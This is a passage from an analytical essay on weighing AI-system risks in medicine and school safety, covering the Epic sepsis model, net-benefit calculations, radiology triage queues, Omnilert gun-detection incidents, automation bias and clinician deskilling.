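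- On a ten-point satisfaction scale, every Infermedica patient gave a score from 8 to 10 and every Manchester patient a score from 6 to 8. In both groups the spread is almost exactly what would result if the three scores were equally common, which is an odd pattern for thousands of real patients.

Boğa warns against drawing causal conclusions. An analyst should leave the mortality result out of any estimate of net risk until someone independent has examined the patient records.

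### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital can buy a warning system without knowing what it adds. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, sold a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. It also raised 6,128 false alarms, about seven for each case it caught.

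The model raised seven false alarms for each case of sepsis it caught, which might be tolerable for a disease that kills so many. But doctors had already begun treating most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so the model added at most 183 useful warnings to what doctors were already doing, with 33 false alarms for each.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Later research helped explain the original weakness. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when tested on predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when the test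 included only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

### Putting misses and false alarms on one scale

The usual way to weigh misses against false alarms is a measure called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). It begins with a single patient and asks how likely an emergency must be before it is worth acting, for instance by sending an ambulance. Call that probability *p*. (Here *p* is a threshold for action, and no longer the base rate.) Let *B* be the good done by acting on a real emergency and *C* the harm done by acting on a harmless case. Someone who is exactly undecided at probability *p* must think that the expected good and the expected harm are equal:

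*pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, and therefore *C*/*B* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

A person who would just act at a probability of 1% is treating a false alarm as 1/99 as bad as a catch is good. Now suppose a system handles *n* patients, with *TP* true positives (emergencies it flags) and *FP* false positives (harmless cases it flags). The total good is *TP* × *B* − *FP* × *C*. Dividing by *n* and by *B* gives the formula:

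net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.007 is equivalent to catching seven emergencies per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The formula has no separate term for missed emergencies because each one already lowers the number of true positives, *TP*, by one.

A hypothetical medical phone line has 10,000 callers, 100 of whom have an emergency. Its staff miss 20 emergencies and raise 990 false alarms, while an AI system would miss 10 and raise 1,980. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 callers at four thresholds for the staff, the AI system, and a policy of treating every call as an emergency.

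| Threshold *p* | False alarms as bad as one miss | Staff | AI | Treat every call as an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 75 | 80 | 50 |
| 1% | 99 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 60 | 50 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | 28 | −14 | −421 |

The AI system catches ten more emergencies than the staff and raises 990 more false alarms, or 99 for each miss it avoids. It is better than the staff only if the benefit of avoiding one miss outweighs the harm of 99 false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, it does worse than ignoring every caller, which has a net benefit of zero.

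Simpler measures would not have shown this. The AI system catches 90% of emergencies, compared with 80% for the alternative, but it rates only 80% of all callers correctly, compared with 90%. Neither measure accounts for how bad each error is.

The trade-off also depends on the base rate. If 500 of the 10,000 had an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, the AI system would avoid 50 misses but cause 950 more false alarms, or 19 for each miss avoided. A hospital, where emergencies are more common, could therefore reasonably adopt a system that a phone line should reject.

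Before rejecting the AI system, though, the phone line should try moving the system's threshold. If it could be set to raise only 990 false alarms and still miss fewer than 20 emergencies, it would beat the staff however missed emergencies are weighed against false alarms. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots differ mainly in where they set their thresholds, which suggests that this is worth testing. When they adjusted each chatbot's thresholds using one set of messages, accuracy improved on a second set and the chatbots caught no fewer emergencies, although both sets described the same cases.

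The formula treats all misses alike, although a missed heart attack is worse than a missed fracture. It also treats all false alarms alike, although one that takes the last free ambulance can delay care for a sicker patient. Finally, not every miss leads to a death. If one missed emergency in 20 led to a death that prompt care would have prevented, avoiding ten misses would save half a life on average, and there would be 1,980 false alarms for each life saved.

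### Who may set the exchange rate

Doctors can estimate how many missed emergencies end in death and how long a false alarm ties up an ambulance, but they have no special authority on how many wasted ambulance trips are worth accepting to avoid one miss. That is a value judgement, and developers often make it without saying so. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that safety training, prompted in part by press coverage of chatbots and mental health, may have pushed the models towards over-triage. Developers have a reason to favour over-triage, since a family may sue over a missed emergency, while the health service pays for the unnecessary appointments. An insurer or hospital that pays for the beds has the opposite incentive.

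Users could choose their own balance between missed cases and false alarms when the consequences fall on them. Someone who would rather waste a night in a waiting room than take a 0.5% risk of dying at home is entitled to that choice. This works badly for a phone line, because callers share the ambulances. Whoever is accountable to the public for both missed emergencies and queues, usually a health authority, should decide for the phone line after hearing from clinicians and patients. Health authorities have not yet settled the matter. Alamoudi and colleagues note that patient triage has no agreed evidence thresholds, and that the NHS announced a national rollout of AI triage through its app in 2026 before anyone had published a prospective study of its safety.

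The authority should choose *p* before it sees the test results, because anyone who knows them can pick a value that favours the system they already prefer. It doesn't need a precise figure. If the people it consults would accept anywhere from 20 to 60 false alarms to avoid one miss, the staff in the example are the better choice throughout that range, and the authority doesn't need to settle the disagreement. If the range is 50 to 200, the choice of system depends on a dispute about values that more accuracy testing can't resolve.

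## Who bears the new risk

Net benefit combines correct detections and false alarms across everyone a system handles, so two systems with the same score may harm different people. When a safety measure shifts risk from one group to another, as passenger airbags shifted risk to children, total risk may rise, fall or stay the same. An analyst therefore needs to know both the change in risk for each group and the total change.

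In hospital imaging, for example, some software looks for signs of an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's list. It doesn't make the radiologist read any faster, so when one patient's scan is read sooner, other patients wait longer.

### How a priority queue moves the delay

Suppose one radiologist takes ten minutes on average to read a scan and is busy 90% of the time. Scans arrive at random, averaging 0.09 a minute. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, as queueing models usually assume, so a reading in progress has ten minutes left on average, however long it has already taken. The radiologist is busy when nine out of ten scans arrive, so the wait for the current reading to end is nine minutes, averaged over all scans.

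It must also wait for the scans ahead of it. If the average wait is *W* minutes, there are 0.09*W* scans in the queue at any time, and reading them takes 0.9*W* minutes. Without priority, therefore:

*W* = 9 + 0.9*W*, which gives *W* = 90 minutes

Now let the software flag 10% of scans, which the radiologist reads first after finishing the current one. A flagged scan waits only for that reading and for other flagged scans, which take up 9% of the radiologist's time:

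*F* = 9 + 0.09*F*, which gives *F* ≈ 9.9 minutes

An unflagged scan waits for the current reading, for flagged and unflagged scans already in the queue, and for any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it:

*U* = 9 + 0.09*F* + 0.81*U* + 0.09*U*, which gives *U* ≈ 98.9 minutes

The average wait over all scans is still 0.1 × 9.9 + 0.9 × 98.9 = 90 minutes. Flagged patients now wait less, but everyone else waits about nine minutes longer, including any patient whose emergency the software misses.

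That does not make the change neutral, because an hour matters far more to some patients than to others. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 scans show an emergency, and the software flags 45 of them along with 55 false alarms. The average wait for an emergency falls from 90 minutes to 19. The five patients whose emergencies are missed each wait nine minutes longer, as do 895 people without an emergency, for whom the delay is mostly a nuisance.

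The delay for missed patients grows quickly if more scans go ahead of them.

| Share of scans read first | Average wait for those scans | Average wait for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 minutes |
| 10% | 10 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 30% | 12 minutes | 123 minutes |
| 60% | 20 minutes | 196 minutes |

The bottom row is realistic for software that sorts scans into several levels of urgency, because an emergency rated as normal goes behind everything else. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated the workflow of a university hospital and warned that missed cases could wait dangerously long for this reason. A hospital can limit these delays by setting a maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the front. This slightly reduces the time saved for flagged patients.

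### What the models and hospital studies found

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built a fuller model of this queue in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). They assumed that the radiologist interrupts the current reading whenever a flagged scan arrives, and they measured the average wait of all patients who have the disease, including those the software misses. For one radiologist who was busy 80% of the time, software that caught 95% of cases saved these patients about 36 minutes on average. The paper's text gives the saving as "about an hour", but that can't be right, because the average wait without the software would be only 40 minutes. On the same assumptions, patients whose disease the software caught would wait about two minutes, while those it missed would wait about 50.

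The time saved shrinks to a few minutes if the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the software helps most in busy, short-staffed clinics. A patient the software misses also loses the most time in those clinics.

They convert minutes into health using a finding that for every 15 minutes sooner that stroke patients are treated, 3.9% of them end up less disabled. If we apply that to the 1,000 scans above, and assume that every emergency is a stroke, that treatment speeds up as much as the reading does, and that the benefit grows linearly with the time saved, about nine of the 45 caught patients would be less disabled. The extra delay for the five missed patients would reduce that number by about 0.1, so under these assumptions the harm shifted to them is far smaller than the gain.

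Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA model leaves out patients with emergencies the software does not look for. If the software flags these patients no more often than it flags healthy people, their average wait in the example rises from 90 minutes to 94. A hospital that buys software only for strokes slightly delays its other urgent patients, and a measure that covers only strokes will not show that delay.

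Hospitals have reported large time savings for the patients whom the software targets. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cites a stroke system associated with a 23-minute reduction in the time from arrival to the start of clot removal. In another hospital setting, the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. These figures cover the patients who benefited. Judging how the software shifts risk between patients also requires data on how long the patients it missed or did not flag had to wait.

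*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) timed reports at all levels of urgency. Eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then, after a four-week break, read the same images in an order chosen by AI. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. Reordering can't explain this drop, because even the normal scans improved, from 826 minutes to 88. The AI also drafted the reports, which cut the median time per report from two minutes to about half a minute. None of these figures measures how long patients waited, because timing began with the radiologist's session.

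The effect of the new order is clearer within each session. Critical scans took 81% of the average time when the radiologists worked in order of arrival, and 51% when they followed the AI's order. This fits the theory, but the result rests on only 28 critical scans from a non-randomised study.

A tool that speeds up reading can leave everybody better off, including patients whose emergencies it misses. If report drafting is as fast as it looks and no less accurate, adding it to software that only reorders the list would reduce risk.

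### Gun detection in schools

AI gun detection can protect some students from being shot while exposing others to armed police. This is a risk transformation because the two groups face different harms, unlike patients in a radiology queue, who all face the same one. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches video from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in 2023 and was using it in all its schools by spring 2024.

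On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was eating a packet of Doritos while he and his friends waited for a ride home from football practice. According to the students' lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's own reviewers passed the alert on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

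- 7:04 p.m.: the alert reached the district.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: two school safety officials and a police representative examined it and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

According to the lawsuit, officers drew their guns, made four teenagers kneel, and handcuffed and searched them. The principal hadn't noticed the cancellation. The state's inspector general for education later found that anyone who enlarged the picture on a phone could overlook the message, The Baltimore Banner reports. Omnilert said in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that "the process functioned as intended". That claim is defensible for the first two minutes, but a school district buys the whole process from camera to police response,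 and that process failed.

The opposite error came nine months earlier. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert software raised no alarm before the shooting. The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras. In a statement published by WPLN News, Omnilert said the school had put the software on about a quarter of its cameras, and that the only one in the cafeteria pointed elsewhere. That camera later detected the guns of the police.

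This miss is probably not a countervailing risk, because schools normally consult their cameras only after an incident, so nobody would have spotted the gun without the software either. The answer could be different if the software is compared with the best alternative. According to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, the district had spent about $1 million on gun detection and started to install walk-through weapon scanners at Antioch only after the shooting. A scanner at the door might have found a concealed gun, although the manufacturer had just settled a federal complaint that it exaggerated what its scanners could do.

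### What is known about the error rates

The inspector general's figures are the best available on false alarms. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the Baltimore County schools over two years required a call to the police, so fewer than one in 2,500 of the original detections did. The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, since some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

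Most of these alerts did little harm because somebody cancelled them. An analyst needs to know how many ended with police confronting a student or searching a school, and some clearly did. The AI Incident Database describes an Omnilert alert after which officers searched a school and found no weapon. In Florida, a clarinet set off a lockdown at a school that used a rival system, ZeroEyes, even though human analysts check the system's alerts. TechSpot notes that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy.

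The miss rate is even less certain, because a gun that no camera or person notices is never counted. The criminologist Beidi Dong told Undark (2026) that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

There is some evidence of benefit. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's system identified six real firearms. How many shootings that prevented, if any, is unknown. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that attackers usually hide a gun until just before they fire, which leaves no time to intervene. Omnilert responds that its system typically starts an emergency response within 20 seconds, and that knowing the attacker's location helps the police even after the first shot. Both points are plausible, but neither establishes how many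 lives the systems save.

### Whether a lower total justifies the transfer

The case for accepting a transfer of risk is that an injury is equally bad whoever suffers it, so a system that injures fewer people is better even if it injures different people. The old system also harms people without their consent. When a hospital reads scans in order of arrival, stroke patients wait behind people with nothing wrong with them. Anyone who rejects the software to protect the five patients it misses has to explain why the 45 it would help count for less.

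The argument is more persuasive if everyone's prospects improve. Before the scan, nobody knows whose emergency the software will miss, and each person with an emergency can expect to wait 19 minutes instead of 90, so even the people whose emergencies it misses had good reason to want it used.

Whether a group of patients benefits depends on how often the software misses their emergencies, but a group can benefit even if the software misses many of them. If the software caught only half the emergencies in some minority group, the average wait for that group's emergencies would still fall, to about 54 minutes. The group would benefit less than others, which is unfair. Its emergencies would wait longer than without the software only if the software flagged them less often than it flags scans in general, here 10%. This is the case for patients with an emergency that the software does not look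 for.

Nobody has shown that school gun detection lowers total harm, which is the first step of the argument. The argument would also need a judgment about how many armed confrontations are as bad as one shooting. The objections below would still matter if someone supplied both.

Students haven't consented to this risk, since they have to attend school and can't opt out of the cameras. A defender can reply that almost no public safety measure would survive if every person had a veto, and that elected school boards exist to make such choices. This is a good reply when the board knows what it is choosing, but a board that doesn't know how often the system sends police after innocent students can hardly have accepted that risk on their behalf. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, recommends involving families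 and students in the decision and publishing the errors, and both steps would make the board's consent more meaningful.

Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead (the Kaldor–Hicks test). The winners don't actually have to pay, so a change can pass the test and leave the losers worse off. The Kenwood students filed their suit in November 2026, 13 months after the event, and are asking for damages and a ban on the system until the district has better procedures.

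A district could promise to pay students whom police wrongly confront, without requiring a lawsuit. Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, or $5.09 per student. If one wrongful confrontation happened each year and the district paid $100,000 for it, the cost would be another 91 cents per student. Officials would also notice false alarms, because the payments would appear in the budget. Payment wouldn't undo the harm. Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that the boy is in therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him. In radiology, compensation is hardly workable, because nobody can tell which patients would have done better if they had waited nine minutes less. There, the better reply is that the loss is small and that the same patient may be at the front of the queue next time.

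The hardest objection is that the new risk may fall on people who are already worse off. All four Kenwood students are Black, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues that technology that summons the police adds to the wrongful suspicion Black children already face. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses objects and ignores race. This is weak evidence because a detector can ignore race and still make more mistakes with dark skin in poor light. A proper test would compare false alarms per hour on camera for different groups. Even equal rates wouldn't rule out bias in how people respond to the alerts. Allen's grandfather wonders whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

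A defender may answer that if shootings also harm disadvantaged students most, removing a system that works would hurt the people the objection is meant to protect. The defender is right if the system works, but is again assuming that it does.

Analysts can account for disadvantage by giving extra weight to harm that falls on people who are already worse off. Suppose a measure prevents ten injuries among well-off people but causes six similar injuries among poor people. Total injuries fall by four, but the weighted harm rises if an injury to a poor person counts more than about 1.7 times (10/6) as much as one to a well-off person. Critics object that such weights treat equal injuries unequally. Defenders reply that the same injury does more lasting damage to someone with less to fall back on. An analyst can report the weight at which the verdict changes without settling this dispute.

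A lower total risk also does not excuse a harm that the operator could easily have avoided. The Kenwood alert was cancelled 11 minutes before the principal passed it on. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. Neither step would make the software worse at detecting guns.

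## Overreliance, lost skill and riskier behaviour

The calculations so far assume that people work as well alongside an AI system as they did before it arrived. That assumption can fail in three ways that people often confuse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, as when a nurse sends a patient home because the software wrongly rated his case as mild. Deskilling is the loss of human skill through reliance on a tool. When the software breaks down, a nurse who has used it for a year may overlook patients she would once have caught. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. The nurse might stop double-checking because she expects the software to catch her mistakes, and any resulting rise in risk is the lulling effect described earlier.

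Automation bias, deskilling and risk compensation each need a different test. Researchers have to give people wrong advice to measure automation bias, and take the tool away to measure deskilling. To detect risk compensation, they have to watch how carefully people work while the tool is running normally.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice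 lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points. Every doctor in the trial had AI advice, so the results can't show whether they would have done better without it.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

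| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

What this means for net risk depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *a* be a doctor's accuracy after correct advice, *b* the accuracy after wrong advice, *u* the accuracy without advice, and *e* the share of advice that is wrong. Advice helps on average if:

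(1 − *e*)*a* + *eb* > *u*, and therefore *e* < (*a* − *u*)/(*a* − *b*)

Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would rate 70% of mammograms correctly on their own. Advice would then help them as long as it was wrong less than about 16% of the time. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, they would get only 62% right. At 5%, they would get 77% right, but automation bias would still cause some errors. In every 1,000 mammograms, wrong advice would lead them to misjudge about 25 that they would have rated correctly alone, while correct advice would prevent about 92 mistakes. This estimate may overstate the AI's benefit, because people probably trust a machine more if it is seldom wrong.

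*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* points out that automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. When detection software misses something, the doctor may therefore miss it too. Showing the AI's reasoning does not reliably correct this bias. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and people defer more when advice is hard to check. Allan Tucker, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, says that a doctor who wrongly overrules a machine has to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel safer.

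Doctors may defer less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how those doctors would respond if the chatbot made a serious error.

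At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, the problem was closer to the opposite. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of 1,000 pieces of advice behind these alerts. The experts judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000. Penda therefore has good reason to press clinicians to accept more alerts, but that pressure would also make it harder for them to reject bad advice.

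### Overreliance in breast screening

Experiments with planted errors can't show whether wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, comes closer because it followed about 106,000 women for cancers that the screening had missed. Lund University explains that in standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

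If radiologists trusted low AI scores too much, they would miss more cancers, and some of these would be found before the next screening. The main outcome was therefore the rate of these "interval cancers". *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. It passed narrowly, since the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

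Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with the same rate of false alarms. But going by these figures, it found about 75 more cancers while preventing only about 11 interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have been found later, but some might never have caused harm, and the women who had them may have received treatment they didn't need.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that overreliance did not cancel out the benefit of AI. It did not test how well the same radiologists would read mammograms if they lost access to the software.

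### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From late 2021, the clinics used the software on randomly chosen days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They measured how often the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

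| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Venet Osmani, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, objects that workload could explain the fall, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

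Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But in more than a third of cases they did not know why the patient was having a colonoscopy, and the adjustment can't remove the effect of a busier clinic. They also acknowledge that rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which could mean that those earlier rates were partly luck.

The bottom row of the table strengthens the objection. Randomised trials of such software have found an average gain of about eight points, so the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%, but it was lower. Either the doctors searched less carefully even with AI on, or something unrelated to AI reduced detection on all days. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. A change in attention, workload or patients seems more likely.

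Even if AI did cause the fall, the fall's effect on health is uncertain. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Such a shift is possible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

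### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the remaining gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last period.

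These results count against lasting deskilling, but they don't rule it out. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may fade once doctors work without the tool again.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, but the doctors also gained experience in that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

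A much larger American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), measured the overall effect more directly by comparing 42 veterans' health facilities that received AI with 97 that had not yet received it. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without it. Deskilling is unlikely to explain the fall, because doctors at those facilities did not have the software. If doctors at the equipped facilities lost skill, the loss was too small to cancel the gain. Dominitz and colleagues still describe the effect on skill as undetermined, and did not measure cancer outcomes. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths.

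### Learning from the tool in Kenya

Rascoff and Revesz complain that analysts look for harmful side effects and ignore beneficial ones. They see no convincing reason why beneficial side effects should be rarer. Learning from an AI tool would be one such benefit, and Penda's clinicians may have learned from theirs.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda clinics and found that clinicians with the AI Consult software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The doctors who rated the notes did not know which clinicians had the tool. Among clinicians who had it, the share of visits in which the software marked at least one part of the notes red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% over 11 weeks. The share stayed between 45% and 50% among the other clinicians, whose notes the software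 checked without showing them the results. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes without being alerted, since the first check happens before they see any alert about that part of the visit.

The clinicians knew that the software was checking their notes, so this did not test their unaided skill. Some of the improvement may have come from better record-keeping, since a missing vital sign, such as blood pressure, could trigger a red alert. Penda also coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked on acting on its alerts, and they may have learned as much from this as from the software. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

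The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues found no clear benefit for patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told the broadcaster that failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a difference. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that sustained reliance on the tool could erode skill, which a trial lasting less than three months could easily miss.

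### When the AI is switched off

Deskilling can also make a tool look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors who use AI on some days may perform worse on the days without it, and trials often use those days for comparison. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, detection was 2.9 points higher with it than without it. But compared with the period before AI, detection was 3.1 points lower on AI days and about 4.5 points lower across all days. If AI caused the whole decline, comparing days with and without it would make the software look beneficial even though introducing it had lowered detection overall.

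Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 200 of 1,000 emergencies a year before they get AI. With AI they miss 140. After relying on it for a year, they would miss 320 if it were always off. If the AI is off for a share *q* of cases, the number of misses is:

140(1 − *q*) + 320*q* = 140 + 180*q*

| Share of cases with AI off | Misses per 1,000 emergencies | Change from before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | −60 |
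| 10% | 158 | −42 |
| 33% | 200 | 0 |
| 50% | 230 | +30 |

A trial in the first week would correctly find that AI prevents 60 misses when it is on, but it would not detect any deskilling. A trial after a year, comparing the same doctors with and without AI, would appear to show that it prevents 180. To work out the true effect, researchers need the miss rate before AI was introduced, the rates with and without it afterwards, and the share of cases that doctors handle without it.

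If the software is off for only 1% of cases, deskilling barely changes the hospital's total number of missed emergencies. But patients who arrive while it is off face a 32% chance of a missed emergency, up from 20% before the hospital had AI. Doctors who have lost skill may also perform worse if they move to a hospital without AI, and trainees who have always had AI may never learn to work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which might reduce both problems.

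### Taking more risk behind a safeguard

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic argument for risk compensation in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other protective equipment in new cars. Peltzman reasoned that drivers weigh the danger of a crash against the benefits of driving faster or less attentively. Equipment that makes crashes less deadly makes risky driving less dangerous, so he expected drivers to do more of it. He used trends from before the rules to predict the death rate without them, and the actual rate was no lower than his prediction. He concluded that the rules had saved people inside cars but that riskier driving had killed more pedestrians, which would be a risk transfer.

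Later evidence mostly supports a weaker claim. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat-belt laws across US states and found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Drivers may respond more to equipment whose effects they can feel. In an experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and crashed about as often as drivers without them. Compensation can cancel the benefit of a safety device, but there is no good reason to assume it usually does.

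Rascoff and Revesz doubt the methods behind claims of lulling effects. An obvious weakness of Peltzman's method is that it depends on a forecast of how many people would have died without the rules. With a somewhat higher forecast, he would have found a large benefit instead of no effect.

Researchers have suggested that AI makes doctors less careful during colonoscopy, but they haven't demonstrated it. Ladabaum (2023) speculates that a "false sense of comfort" may lead doctors to expose the bowel wall less thoroughly. An experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on, which would be consistent with less careful examination. But doctors don't seem to rush, since they spent longer on the examination with AI in Norway and the same time in the American study. Time is only a rough measure of care, so these results don't settle the question.

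### Whether organisations compensate too

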